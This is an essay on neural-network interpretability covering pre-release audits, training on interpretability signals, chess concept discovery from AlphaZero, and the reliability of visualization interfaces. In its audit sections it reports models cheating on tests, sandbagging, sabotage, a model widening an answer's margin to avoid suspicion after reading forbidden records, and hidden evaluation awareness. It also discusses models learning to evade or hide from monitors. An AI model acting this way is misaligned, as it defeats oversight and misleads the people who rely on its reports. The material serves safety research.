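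Some of the interpretability tools produced relevant evidence that the agent did not use. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The article's interfaces could fail in the same way if a reviewer saw a picture of the marker channel and mistook it for part of the collarbone.

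The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a better investigator might learn more from the same evidence. The planted faults may also have favoured the prompting tools. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that the more readily a model put its planted bias into words, the more often an auditor found the bias by prompting alone (a correlation of 0.79). GoogLeNet doesn't produce text, so the nearest equivalent to prompting would be to show it more photographs.

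Interpretability tools looked somewhat better in a game about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Sheshadri and colleagues note that prompting was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. The UK's AI Security Institute found sparse autoencoders useful for identifying them, along with linear probes, which are simple formulas that test for one property in the activations. Both could be fragile and easily confounded. Training a model on the task effectively eliminated sandbagging but was less effective for detecting it. Outside testers also don't always have the access needed to train a model.

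### Audits before release

By 2026, Anthropic was auditing its new models before release, and it tested the procedure. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent put all five through about 700 scenarios and produced some 2,100 transcripts. A researcher then had two hours to review the results and identified all five models correctly.

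The agent's summary and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, the agent had nearly always flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of them. The researcher found the evidence by reading the worst-scoring transcripts. Summaries of neurons and classes have the same weakness, which suggests that an auditor should keep the most unusual cases alongside the averages.

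This audit relied on the models' behaviour, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour. For the real audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also looked at activations. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The natural language autoencoder indicated that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language, often before the question contained any plausible clue. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

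In this example, people noticed odd behaviour first and used interpretability to explain it. The same was true when a rigged calculator gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492 to a sum, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. Its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this. The article's interfaces suit this kind of work because they start from a particular output that somebody wants to understand.

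Such explanations can affect how worried an auditor should be. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, its report on testing the model, describes an early version that was told not to read certain database records. The model ran a search that was too broad, saw the answer to its task, and submitted it with a widened margin of error to avoid suspicion. No worrying features were active during the search, which suggests that the model saw the answer by accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion became active while the model was choosing the margin. The model had also written openly about making the margin look plausible, so an auditor could have seen the cover-up without these tools.

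Anthropic had less success using internal features to explain how training had changed the model's misbehaviour. The effects of single features often shifted during training, and researchers found it difficult to attribute the changes to any of them. In some cases they could trace a behaviour to its source by searching the training data for key phrases.

The strongest argument for looking inside a model before its release is that it may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Behavioural audits are then unreliable, and they can't detect the problem if the model doesn't mention the test. In the audit of Mythos Preview, the model showed signs of recognizing an evaluation in 7.6% of its turns, and it usually didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such signs in Opus 4.6 in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being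 tested.

Nobody can check these figures against what the model represents. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed that the signs generally became less frequent when the tests were made more realistic, and that the signs were rare in ordinary use. The tool flagged two of 50 transcripts of coding work inside Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

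## Using interpretability to correct a model during training

In its paragraph on feedback, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* suggests using interpretability while a model is still learning, so that people can object to its reasons as well as its answers. Hubinger's 2019 account of Olah's views compares this to asking students to show their work. An audit comes later and can give a reviewer grounds to reject the model, but it doesn't repair the model.

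### What feedback on answers misses

The proposal extends a method for teaching goals that nobody can write down as a formula. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. From these choices they trained a reward model to score behaviour. If it gives the two clips total scores of $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

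$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

A lead of 2 points, for example, means a probability of about 88%. The researchers adjusted the reward model until its predictions fitted people's choices, and trained the robot or game player to earn high scores. Developers of language models use variants of this method to shape how their models respond.

People who compare clips or answers see only the model's behaviour, and some faults hardly show in it. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model meant to help prioritize care for pneumonia patients. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital. This was true in the records, but only because these patients had received better care from the start. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Anyone checking the predictions against the records would have found nothing wrong,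 but a doctor who saw that the model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk could have objected at once.

Suppose a model that scores loan applications marks down one ethnic group very slightly. An evaluator reading one application at a time couldn't notice, because each score would look reasonable. But if an interface showed a feature for ethnicity counting against the applicant, a single application might be enough to reveal the discrimination.

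### From an objection to a change in the weights

Olah and his co-authors point out in a note that essentially all their techniques are differentiable. This means a program can calculate how a small change in each of the network's weights would change what the technique displays. Training already relies on such calculations, so it can use a reviewer's objection in the same way. The article doesn't give a formula, but the simplest version would be

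$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda P$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the quantity that training reduces. $L_{\text{task}}$ measures how wrong the answers are, $P$ measures how much the model relies on reasoning the reviewer has rejected, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight $P$ gets. The model will keep using the rejected reasoning if $\lambda$ is too small, and training will do too little to make the answers correct if it is too large.

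For the pneumonia classifier, the reviewer has found a channel that detects the metal marker and wants the model to stop using it. $P$ could be the square of that channel's attribution, summed over the training X-rays. In the invented example from the audit, the marker contributed 3 to the pneumonia score, so that X-ray adds 9 to the penalty. If training cuts the contribution to 0.3, the X-ray adds only 0.09. The penalty pushes the model toward using the lungs instead, provided they contain enough information to get the labels right.

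This only deals with one objection to one channel. The article leaves open how to handle many objections from many reviewers, but developers would probably need to train a reward model on people's judgments about the model's reasons, much as Christiano and colleagues did with judgments about behaviour.

### A precedent from 2017

Ross and colleagues had already trained networks with such a penalty a year before the article, which uses almost the same phrase about right reasons but doesn't cite them. (DARPA, which gave only extra credit for correctability, was among their funders.) Their penalty applies to the input. For each training example $n$, a person can mark any input value $d$ as irrelevant by setting $m_{nd} = 1$. The rest of the mask is zero. The loss is

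$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk} \log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} \Big( m_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is small when the network gives a high probability $\hat{y}_{nk}$ to the correct class, for which $y_{nk}$ is 1. The second is large when a small change in a value marked irrelevant would change the network's probabilities. The third is a routine penalty on large weights $\theta_i$.

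The researchers penalized reliance on the wrong inputs rather than rewarding reliance on the right ones, because nobody knows in advance how large the right gradients should be. A confident network may have small gradients everywhere, even for inputs that matter. The researchers also chose to penalize reliance on the marked inputs rather than delete them, because people's annotations may be imprecise.

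Their clearest test used handwritten digits. They put a small grey square in a random corner of each image. In training, the shade depended on the digit (for digit $y$ it was $255 - 25y$), so a network could identify the digit from the shade alone. The shade was random in the test images.

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits, no square | 98% | 96% |
| Grey square, no penalty | 99.6% | 55% |
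| Grey square, penalty on the square | – | about 96% |

The penalty removed essentially all the damage. It also worked on a table of tumour measurements to which the researchers had added irrelevant measurements of flowers. When they took the flower measurements out of the test set, average accuracy fell from 92% to 81% without the penalty but barely changed with it.

Not every training example has to be annotated. In a toy problem where two rules both gave the right answer, about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the data, were needed to move a network from one rule to the other. Fifty were enough if every training step included some of them.

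Choosing $\lambda_1$ is one practical difficulty. Developers normally try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out data, but if that data has the same misleading pattern, the model that exploits the pattern will score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the terms for right answers and right reasons are about equal in size.

These results are good evidence that a penalty on reasons can work when somebody knows what to penalize, as the researchers did here because they had planted the squares themselves. When nobody knows, they suggest training a series of models, each penalized for relying on whatever the previous ones relied on, and letting an expert pick the one with the best reasons. On the digits, the second model in the series already did not rely on the squares. The paper doesn't report trying the method with experts.

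Marking pixels is also of limited use for correcting a bias against an ethnic group because that bias, unlike a grey square, has no position in the image. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that masks may be hard to specify when individual inputs mean little to people. The interfaces in "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" could help, because a reviewer could object to a channel wherever in the image it fires.

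### When the model learns to look right

Olah and his co-authors identified the main danger, warning that training a model to look good in an interface "may lead to the model fooling us." In a note, they add that people had occasionally discussed related ideas as "cognitive steganography". Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote an entry on the term for Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. The entry, *Cognitive steganography*, describes an AI that is already trying to deceive its programmers and hides its plans from their monitoring tools. It might do its calculations where the tools can't read them, disguise them as thoughts about something else, or hide warning signs among false alarms. The entry is undated and the article gives no source for the term, so the shared wording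 is the only link between them.

Unlike Yudkowsky's warning, the article's doesn't depend on an AI that wants to deceive people. Suppose training penalizes the pneumonia classifier's marker channel. Training could reduce the penalty by making the model ignore the marker, but it could also spread detection of the marker across ten other channels, each adding 0.3 to the score. The penalized channel would then contribute nothing and the interface would show no obvious problem, but the marker would still add 3 to the score. This could happen without anyone planning it, because training moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss.

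*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a post from March 2026, explains why the second outcome may be the easier one. It gives the example of a hypothetical probe for detecting cheating. The tendency to cheat may involve circuits all over the network, while the probe measures a single direction in the activations. Rotating that direction slightly takes far less training than changing large circuits.

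Checking a model with an interpretability tool is different from training the model on the tool's reading. A reviewer who inspects five finished classifiers and rejects the three that use the marker channel makes only a few choices, among models trained without the tool. There is a small risk that the reviewer keeps a classifier that relies on the marker in a way the tool doesn't detect. Training on the reading adjusts every weight thousands of times to improve the reading. If the reading can improve without the fault being fixed, training is much more likely than the reviewer's selection to produce a model with an undetected fault.

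In the digit experiment, accuracy on test images with random squares settled the matter, because it didn't depend on the gradients that the penalty used. But people can only run such a check for a fault they already know about, and the article proposed feedback on reasons partly to address faults that people would otherwise miss.

### Internal features as a source of reward

Recent work has mostly used internal features to improve the reward that a language model trains on. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model that scores answers using a list of readable features, so people can see which features contributed to a score and adjust them. It reportedly also aligned models better than conventional reward models. This method makes the reward model easier to interpret, but not the language model being trained.

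In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used internal features to reduce hallucinations, meaning false claims that a model presents as fact. They worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with public weights, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A stronger model with web search first labelled claims in Gemma's answers as true or false. The researchers then trained probes to predict these labels from Gemma's activations. When a probe flags a claim, Gemma has to maintain, retract or correct it, and further probes score the response. The reward combines these scores with ratings for legibility and staying on topic.

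The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but training accounts for only part of this:

- The trained model made 10% fewer false claims without any help from the probes.
- Inserting the corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it accounted for another 35 percentage points, because the rest of the answer then contained fewer errors.
- The remaining 13 points came from the corrections themselves.

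The original, untrained model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not improve by saying less. Scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with the probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 for the stronger model with web search.

Prasad and colleagues tried to keep the model from fooling the reward probes by running them on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model couldn't fool the probes by changing its own activations, because the probes weren't run on those during training. It would have had to write text that produced misleading activations in the frozen copy. This seems to have worked, and the probes did just as well when the researchers later ran them on the trained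 model itself. The researchers caution that more training might change that.

However, the safeguard changes what the reward measures. The frozen copy's activations indicate whether Gemma represents a correction as sound, but not why the trained model wrote it. The reward therefore uses the frozen copy's internal features to evaluate the answer, whereas the article described feedback on the model's decision process.

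### Whether training spoils the tool for audits

Prasad and colleagues work at Goodfire, an interpretability company that wants to make such training routine. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) describes a model learning mathematics from text written in pirate slang. The company uses each feature's activation and a gradient to measure how strongly the training text pushes on that feature, much as the article does for attribution. The features include mathematics and pirate speech, but also incidental ones such as sentences beginning with "So". A person could then say "stop talking like a pirate", and the program would keep the mathematics and discard the rest. Goodfire reports that simply deleting the pirate direction from each update fails because the model learns another way to express pirate speech, but that other methods have worked so far.

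In 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique." On this view, developers should train only on a model's outputs, because they need the tools to find out when it misbehaves. The worry has some precedent, since researchers have found that language models can learn to hide their reasoning when training penalizes what they write in it. *goodfire and training on interpretability*, a February 2026 post by Satya Benson, applied the rule to Goodfire, though Benson wasn't sure whether choosing among the parts of an update avoids the problem.

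Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, accepts the rule for ordinary language models but makes an exception for a system that stores beliefs separately from desires, as he thinks the brain does. If the tool reads the beliefs and the reward changes only the desires, training puts no direct pressure on the beliefs to become unreadable. He later added that such a system could still happen to find a deceptive plan that the tool misses, and be rewarded for repeating it.

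Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, disagrees with treating all use of interpretability in training as forbidden. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), he argues that all training pushes a model towards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that nobody has shown internal measures to be worse stand-ins than outputs. He also argues that a penalty can work even if the model could evade it, as long as the model has an acceptable way to do the task and switching to it is easier than evading the penalty. He is more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe as the model trains, since these could eventually produce a model that no probe can read.

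Several people replied that developers need at least one detector that is never used in training. One added that companies would adopt any useful method unless somebody had already proved that it leads models to hide from detectors, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answered that interpretability includes many tools, and that breaking one may leave others intact. Goodfire similarly proposes using tools that need little compute during training and keeping slower, more thorough ones for the final test. It concedes that this is hypothetical and that tools that share assumptions might fail together.

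Nanda is probably right that only experiments can settle how much damage is done, and in which cases. But the critics have the better argument about what to do in the meantime. A reviewer who has to approve the pneumonia classifier can't treat a clean reading as independent evidence if the developers trained the model to produce it, even when that training also fixed the fault.

### The closest match to the article's proposal

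Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, also mostly from Goodfire, come nearest to combining an interface with correction. They start from preference data, which consists of prompts with two answers each, one chosen and one rejected. Before training on it, a developer would like to know what else it teaches besides good answers. Their program uses a sparse autoencoder to find features in the answers and sorts features and examples into clusters. For a cluster of examples $B_k$ and a cluster of features $R_m$, it computes

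$$\Delta_{k,m} = \mathbb{E}_{i \in B_k}[u_{i,m}] - \mathbb{E}_{i \notin B_k}[u_{i,m}]$$

where $u_{i,m}$ is positive if the features appear more in the chosen answer than in the rejected one. Subtracting the average for all other examples removes general tendencies, such as chosen answers being longer. An interactive viewer ranks the strongest pairs and shows examples, so a person can see that the data rewards, say, flattery in answers about physics.

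The person can then object. If $s(x,y)$ measures how strongly answer $y$ to prompt $x$ expresses the unwanted concept, the new reward is

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

This is the same idea as adding $\lambda P$ to a loss, with a minus sign because training increases a reward.

The viewer was good at predicting what an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would learn from a widely used public dataset. Its predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how the model's answers changed across clusters of features, and 58% when the predictions were about particular kinds of prompt. The researchers discovered that the dataset taught models to comply with some dangerous requests, and safety tests confirmed this. Of the corrections they tried on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, only the changed reward fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing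 refusals of harmless ones.

It was much less precise with narrower faults. Penalizing one kind of formatting, such as bold text, often reduced others, such as emojis and tables. Bhalla and colleagues also tried to remove four behaviours that the data encouraged only in particular contexts: flattering people's physics theories, writing questionable fan fiction, recognizing which benchmark a question came from, and adding made-up links to answers on sensitive topics. Even with the best correction for each, only the made-up links showed a statistically reliable improvement. The researchers suspect that the other behaviours were too entangled with more general ones, and that the data contained too few examples. These results are discouraging for the article's proposal, which was meant for faults that are subtle or rarely surface in training.

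One of their experiments also bears on the dispute over audits. They tried to strengthen refusals by adding a "refusal" direction to the model's activations during training. Afterwards, that direction had less effect on the model. A direction recalculated from the trained model was also weaker, but by a smaller amount. A version of the method that worked with the rejected answers largely avoided this problem. Training on a model's internals can therefore make an interpretability tool less effective, but how much depends on how the training is done.

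The score $s(x,y)$ still describes what an answer contains, and the viewer describes a dataset. Neither shows a reviewer how the model reached a particular decision. Bhalla and colleagues themselves chose which concepts to correct, and their main experiments don't test whether other people could use the viewer to find faults.

No experiment appears to have tested the proposal as the article described it, with people judging a model's decision process through an interface and the model learning from their judgments. Researchers could test it by planting faults in a model, showing one group of evaluators only the model's answers and giving another group the interface as well, training a copy of the model on each group's feedback, and counting the planted faults that remain in each copy.

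## What people can learn from a network

Some people look inside a network to learn about its subject, not to use, approve or retrain it. A lung specialist might study the pneumonia classifier and find a channel that responds to a faint texture no textbook mentions. If patients with that texture turn out to fall ill more often, the specialist has learned something about pneumonia that stays true even if the hospital stops using the classifier.

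*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* says little about this use. Its first sentence mentions scientific curiosity, and it comes near the subject again only when it argues for labelling neurons with pictures instead of words. There, Olah and his co-authors suggest that some of a network's abstractions may "appear alien to us". Someone who studied the pictures for long enough might learn such an abstraction and start using it, but the article doesn't mention this possibility.

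Two of the first four works in the article's reference list argue for something like that. Olah wrote one, and Shan Carter, another of the article's authors, co-wrote the other.

### A telescope for data

In *Visualizing Representations*, Olah compared pictures of a network's activations to the view through a telescope. People learn something about a telescope by watching how it magnifies the night sky, but what they learn about the stars is more remarkable. A network similarly transforms its data into a form with more visible structure, so people can learn about the data from a picture of the activations.

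Olah's main example was a map of Wikipedia. A network had learned to represent each English-language article as a list of numbers, and Olah used t-SNE to map a random sample of the articles. A few large regions, including sports, music, films and species, made up much of the map. Olah hadn't expected sports to take up so much room, and he attributed this to the many athletes, teams, stadiums and seasons that have their own articles. This is a fact about Wikipedia that the network only made easier to see. Olah wasn't sure the map was very useful.

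Sometimes people learn about a quirk of the network rather than about its subject. When Olah mapped the sentences inside a network that translated English into French, they were grouped mostly by their first word. This probably reflects how the network translates more than how English works.

The two can be hard to tell apart. In networks that represent words as lists of numbers, differences between words often carry meaning:

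$$v(\text{woman}) - v(\text{man}) \approx v(\text{queen}) - v(\text{king})$$

Olah looked for the words furthest in the masculine and feminine directions. The masculine words tended to concern the military, leadership and sports, and the feminine words reproduction, romance and healthcare. He thought this reflected the culture that produced the text, and he hoped sociologists could use the method. He warned, however, that the results depend on the texts and the model. A reviewer who found the same associations in a program for sorting job applications would consider them a flaw.

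Anyone who wants to learn about the world from a network has to check what they find against independent evidence, because it may only be true of the data. For example, a lung specialist who studied the channel that detects the metal marker in the hospital's X-rays would learn that the hospital used a portable machine for its sickest patients, which has nothing to do with lungs.

Olah hoped for more than a map of Wikipedia. He quoted the mathematician Richard Hamming, who suggested that there may be thoughts people can't think, just as there are odours that dogs can smell and people can't. The designer Bret Victor had answered that people build tools, such as microscopes, to observe what their senses can't detect. Olah wanted networks to make data such as the readings from particle collisions accessible to people in the same way. But he admitted that networks don't learn representations that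 suit the human brain, and that he had no idea how to make them do so. He thought the user interface could determine whether AI became a black box or "a cognitive tool that extends the human mind."

### New concepts from a font tool

Carter and Nielsen (2017) developed this thought about interfaces in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*. People usually use a computer to solve a problem for them, such as choosing a move in Go or classifying an image, which Carter and Nielsen call cognitive outsourcing. They were more interested in cognitive transformation, where a tool gives its users new things to think with. People invented words, maps and algebra, and those who learn them eventually think in them. Experienced Photoshop users plan edits in terms of layers and clone stamps, which nobody could have done before the program existed.

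Their clearest example is a tool for designing fonts. An image of one letter at 64 by 64 pixels takes 4,096 numbers to describe. A network trained on more than 50,000 fonts learned to produce such images from only 40 numbers. To build a control for boldness, the user picks some bold fonts and some ordinary ones. The program averages the 40 numbers for each set and subtracts one average from the other. Adding a multiple of this difference to any font $z$ makes it bolder:

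$$z' = z + \alpha\,\big(\bar{z}_{\text{bold}} - \bar{z}_{\text{ordinary}}\big)$$

A beginner would probably make a letter bold by thickening every stroke. In a capital A, that quickly fills in the small triangle at the top. The font tool moves the crossbar down and thickens the inner edges more slowly than the outer ones, so the triangle stays open and the letter legible. Professional designers do the same, but the network learned the rule from the fonts without anyone programming it. A user who plays with the control for a while may start trying to keep the enclosed space open, even when drawing letters by hand.

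Carter and Nielsen don't report testing whether users learn this. They also concede that the principle is only implicit in the model, so they had to notice it and put it into words themselves. The tool also has ordinary faults, such as serifs that start to vanish at heavy weights and many capital Qs that lose their tails. The method can pick up accidents in the data as readily as principles. In some models of faces, adding a smile also makes the face more feminine, because more of the women in the training photographs were smiling.

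The example is also limited because type designers already knew about the triangle, so it would be new only to beginners. Carter and Nielsen hoped for more in the long run. They wondered whether someone might discover cubism by exploring a model trained on paintings from before cubism, though they thought this was well beyond the models of 2017.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" takes some of its vocabulary from Carter and Nielsen, who wanted interfaces to "reify" deep principles, meaning to turn them into things a user can handle. In its second sentence, the article calls for interfaces that reify abstractions, but it leaves out Carter and Nielsen's account of what happens to the user.

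### How a learner differs from a user or an overseer

DARPA wanted explanations that an analyst or a soldier could follow without studying neural networks. Carter and Nielsen were suspicious of interfaces that are easy at first sight, because people learn little from a display made only of familiar parts. They point out that Richard Feynman's diagrams mystified other physicists when he presented them in 1948. The diagrams later became a standard way to think about particles. A doctor between two patients doesn't have time to learn a strange display, but a researcher can spend months on one if it leads to new understanding.

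Their test of success was whether a tool is "helping humans think and create in new ways", and whether scientists use it to understand things they otherwise couldn't. A stricter test would be whether a person can now do or know something new with the network switched off. The doctor could rely on the classifier appropriately and still fail this test, since the doctor may have learned nothing about pneumonia. A reviewer could also fail it, even if their audit found every fault.

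The learner can also tolerate some mistakes that an overseer can't. A chess player who misreads what a network is doing can still get a good idea from the misreading, but a reviewer who approves a classifier because of a misreading has made an error.

Hubinger's 2019 account of Olah's views called the idea of learning from a network "microscope AI", and Olah credited much of the idea to Carter and Nielsen. In a comment under that account, Olah wrote that models trained on ImageNet had taught him more than he ever needed to know about telling dog breeds apart. Dog breeders presumably knew most of it already, so this example is like the letter A. A harder test would be for experts to learn something from a network that no expert knew.

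### Filan's objection about Go

Go looked like a good place to test whether people can learn from a network. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten one of the best human players in 2016, and free programs later became even stronger. When asked about AlphaGo's successor, Olah guessed that it had abstractions human players lacked and hoped that people could understand them with enough effort, though he called this "wild speculation".

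Daniel Filan raised a difficulty in a later comment on the same post. Players had learned a lot from the programs, but only by watching what the programs played and recommended. Players had changed their minds about which corner sequences favour which side, and they used the programs' win probabilities to review their own games. As far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside the programs, though some researchers had tried visualizing the networks. Nor did anyone seem to know whether the programs had learned the mathematical theory of the late endgame, the one part of Go where researchers could check the answer exactly. Filan wasn't sure whether people had tried and failed or had hardly tried.

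This is a strong objection because it distinguishes between what people learn from a network's behaviour and what they learn from its internals. The most famous thing people learned from AlphaGo was a surprising 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which they could see on the board without looking inside the network.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The best answer so far comes from chess. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that many human concepts could nevertheless be predicted from its activations. Non-negative matrix factorization, which the article uses to group neurons, also revealed several patterns that people could interpret. These findings help explain AlphaZero, but they don't give chess players new knowledge.

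Strong chess networks may also contain representations that don't match human concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting toward "alien representations". The drop in accuracy doesn't prove this, since a layer might just discard information that the network no longer needs.

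*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a direct search for unfamiliar concepts. The program had to find the concepts itself, whereas TCAV, an earlier method by co-author Been Kim, needs the user to supply one.

AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a worse line that it had considered. Let $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ be a layer's activations after $t$ moves of each. The program looks for a vector $v$, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

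$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t$$

The vector then stands for something consistently more present in the better plan. The researchers reversed the inequality to find things consistently less present in it.

Most vectors found this way are useless, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second tested for novelty by keeping a concept only if the researchers could reconstruct its vector better from the activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set.

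Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each first attempted puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally attempted new ones. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

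| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural way to develop the piece. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first. This provokes Black into attacking it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3 anyway, but the pawn's advance has weakened the cover around Black's king. In the line AlphaZero calculated, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which normally loses. Here White comes out better, but only because the pawn is on h6. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of them afterwards.

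Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept, roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive ends, but that description would fit a lot of good chess. They admit that it isn't immediately clear what the puzzles have in common. The concept may be an abstraction that people can learn from examples but can't name, as the article predicted. Or the vector may not correspond to any single idea, and the grandmasters may have learned several smaller things.

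The researchers call the study a proof of concept, and the results support no stronger claim. With only four grandmasters and about a dozen puzzles each, differences in puzzle difficulty could account for some of the gain. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for more unusual moves. To rule this out for the machine student, the researchers also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned less. They did not run this comparison with the grandmasters, who studied moves on a board, although AlphaZero's internals determined which positions they saw. So the study is decent evidence that world champions can learn from AlphaZero, and weaker evidence that they needed the concept vectors to do it.

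Filan's objection therefore no longer holds in its general form. People have used the internals of a chess-playing network to find ideas that were new to the best players, and have taught at least some of them. But this doesn't show that anyone has done the same in Go or checked what Go programs have learned about the endgame.

Learning from a network is harder still in the sciences. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because centuries of games record what people know, and because new ideas are easier to judge there than in science or medicine. They suggest that their method could be adapted to other systems but didn't try it. The lung specialist faced with an unfamiliar texture has no AlphaZero to check answers against, and would have to follow patients long enough to see who fell ill.

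## Whether the interfaces themselves can be trusted

A specialist who learns from a channel's picture, a doctor who acts on an explanation and a reviewer who audits a classifier all assume that the display is accurate. Olah and his co-authors called their interfaces speculative, and near the end of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* they ask how far people should trust them. DARPA's program, by contrast, was about trust in the AI system.

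The displays depend on two assumptions. The first is that neurons have much the same meaning in every image and that feature visualization shows that meaning correctly. Otherwise, a semantic dictionary would pair activations with the wrong pictures. The second is that attribution makes sense and that at least one existing method calculates it reliably. Otherwise, the Labrador interface would pick out the wrong channels. Olah and his co-authors concluded that many of GoogLeNet's neurons have a clear meaning and that attribution works well enough between the network's higher layers.

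### A standard from data graphics

An interface can also mislead people without containing an error. Olah and his co-authors expected a key marker of trustworthiness to be "interfaces that do not mislead", meaning that the information displayed should not lead users to false conclusions about the model. They saw a similar principle in Jock Mackinlay's 1986 work on automating chart design. If a bar chart of cars used the length of each bar to show the country where the car was made, every label could be correct, and readers would still think that the cars with long bars had more of something.

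A semantic dictionary can mislead readers in a similar way. It shows a channel's activation next to a picture that activates the channel as strongly as possible. If the picture shows a floppy ear and the activation is moderate, a reader will probably conclude that the photograph contains something a bit like a floppy ear. But the channel may also respond moderately to folds in a blanket, which the picture doesn't show, so the reader's conclusion could be wrong even though the number and the picture are both correct.

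This standard is demanding because it concerns what people conclude from the display. Testing it requires showing the display to people and asking them questions about the network that have known answers. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" reports no such test, and Olah and his co-authors concede that their interfaces have room to improve in this respect.

### The evidence that neurons mean something

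"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" relies on earlier work instead. Other researchers had found meaningful directions in networks, such as those behind the word arithmetic that turns "king" into "queen". For GoogLeNet, the article refers to the 2017 study *Feature Visualization*. In that study, Olah and two colleagues made pictures without a second model's help, generated varied pictures for the same neuron, and looked at photographs that activated it to different degrees. The photographs directly check for the problem with the blanket.

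These are sensible checks, but the researchers judged the results themselves and wrote of "many" neurons without giving a count. They had also found "poly-semantic" neurons, which respond to a mixture of things such as cats and cars. Olah and his co-authors thought a feature could be worth treating as a detector even if it was imperfect. That is reasonable for somebody exploring a network, but a reviewer who has to approve one would want to know how often the detectors misfire.

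### Testing the pictures on people

If a picture shows what a channel detects, people who have seen it should be able to predict which photographs will activate the channel. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using GoogLeNet and the visualization method from 2017. Participants studied reference images for a channel, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The ten people in the first experiment were right 82% of the time when the reference images were feature visualizations, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs that activated the channel as reference images, they were right 92% of the time, more confident, and about 3.7 seconds faster.

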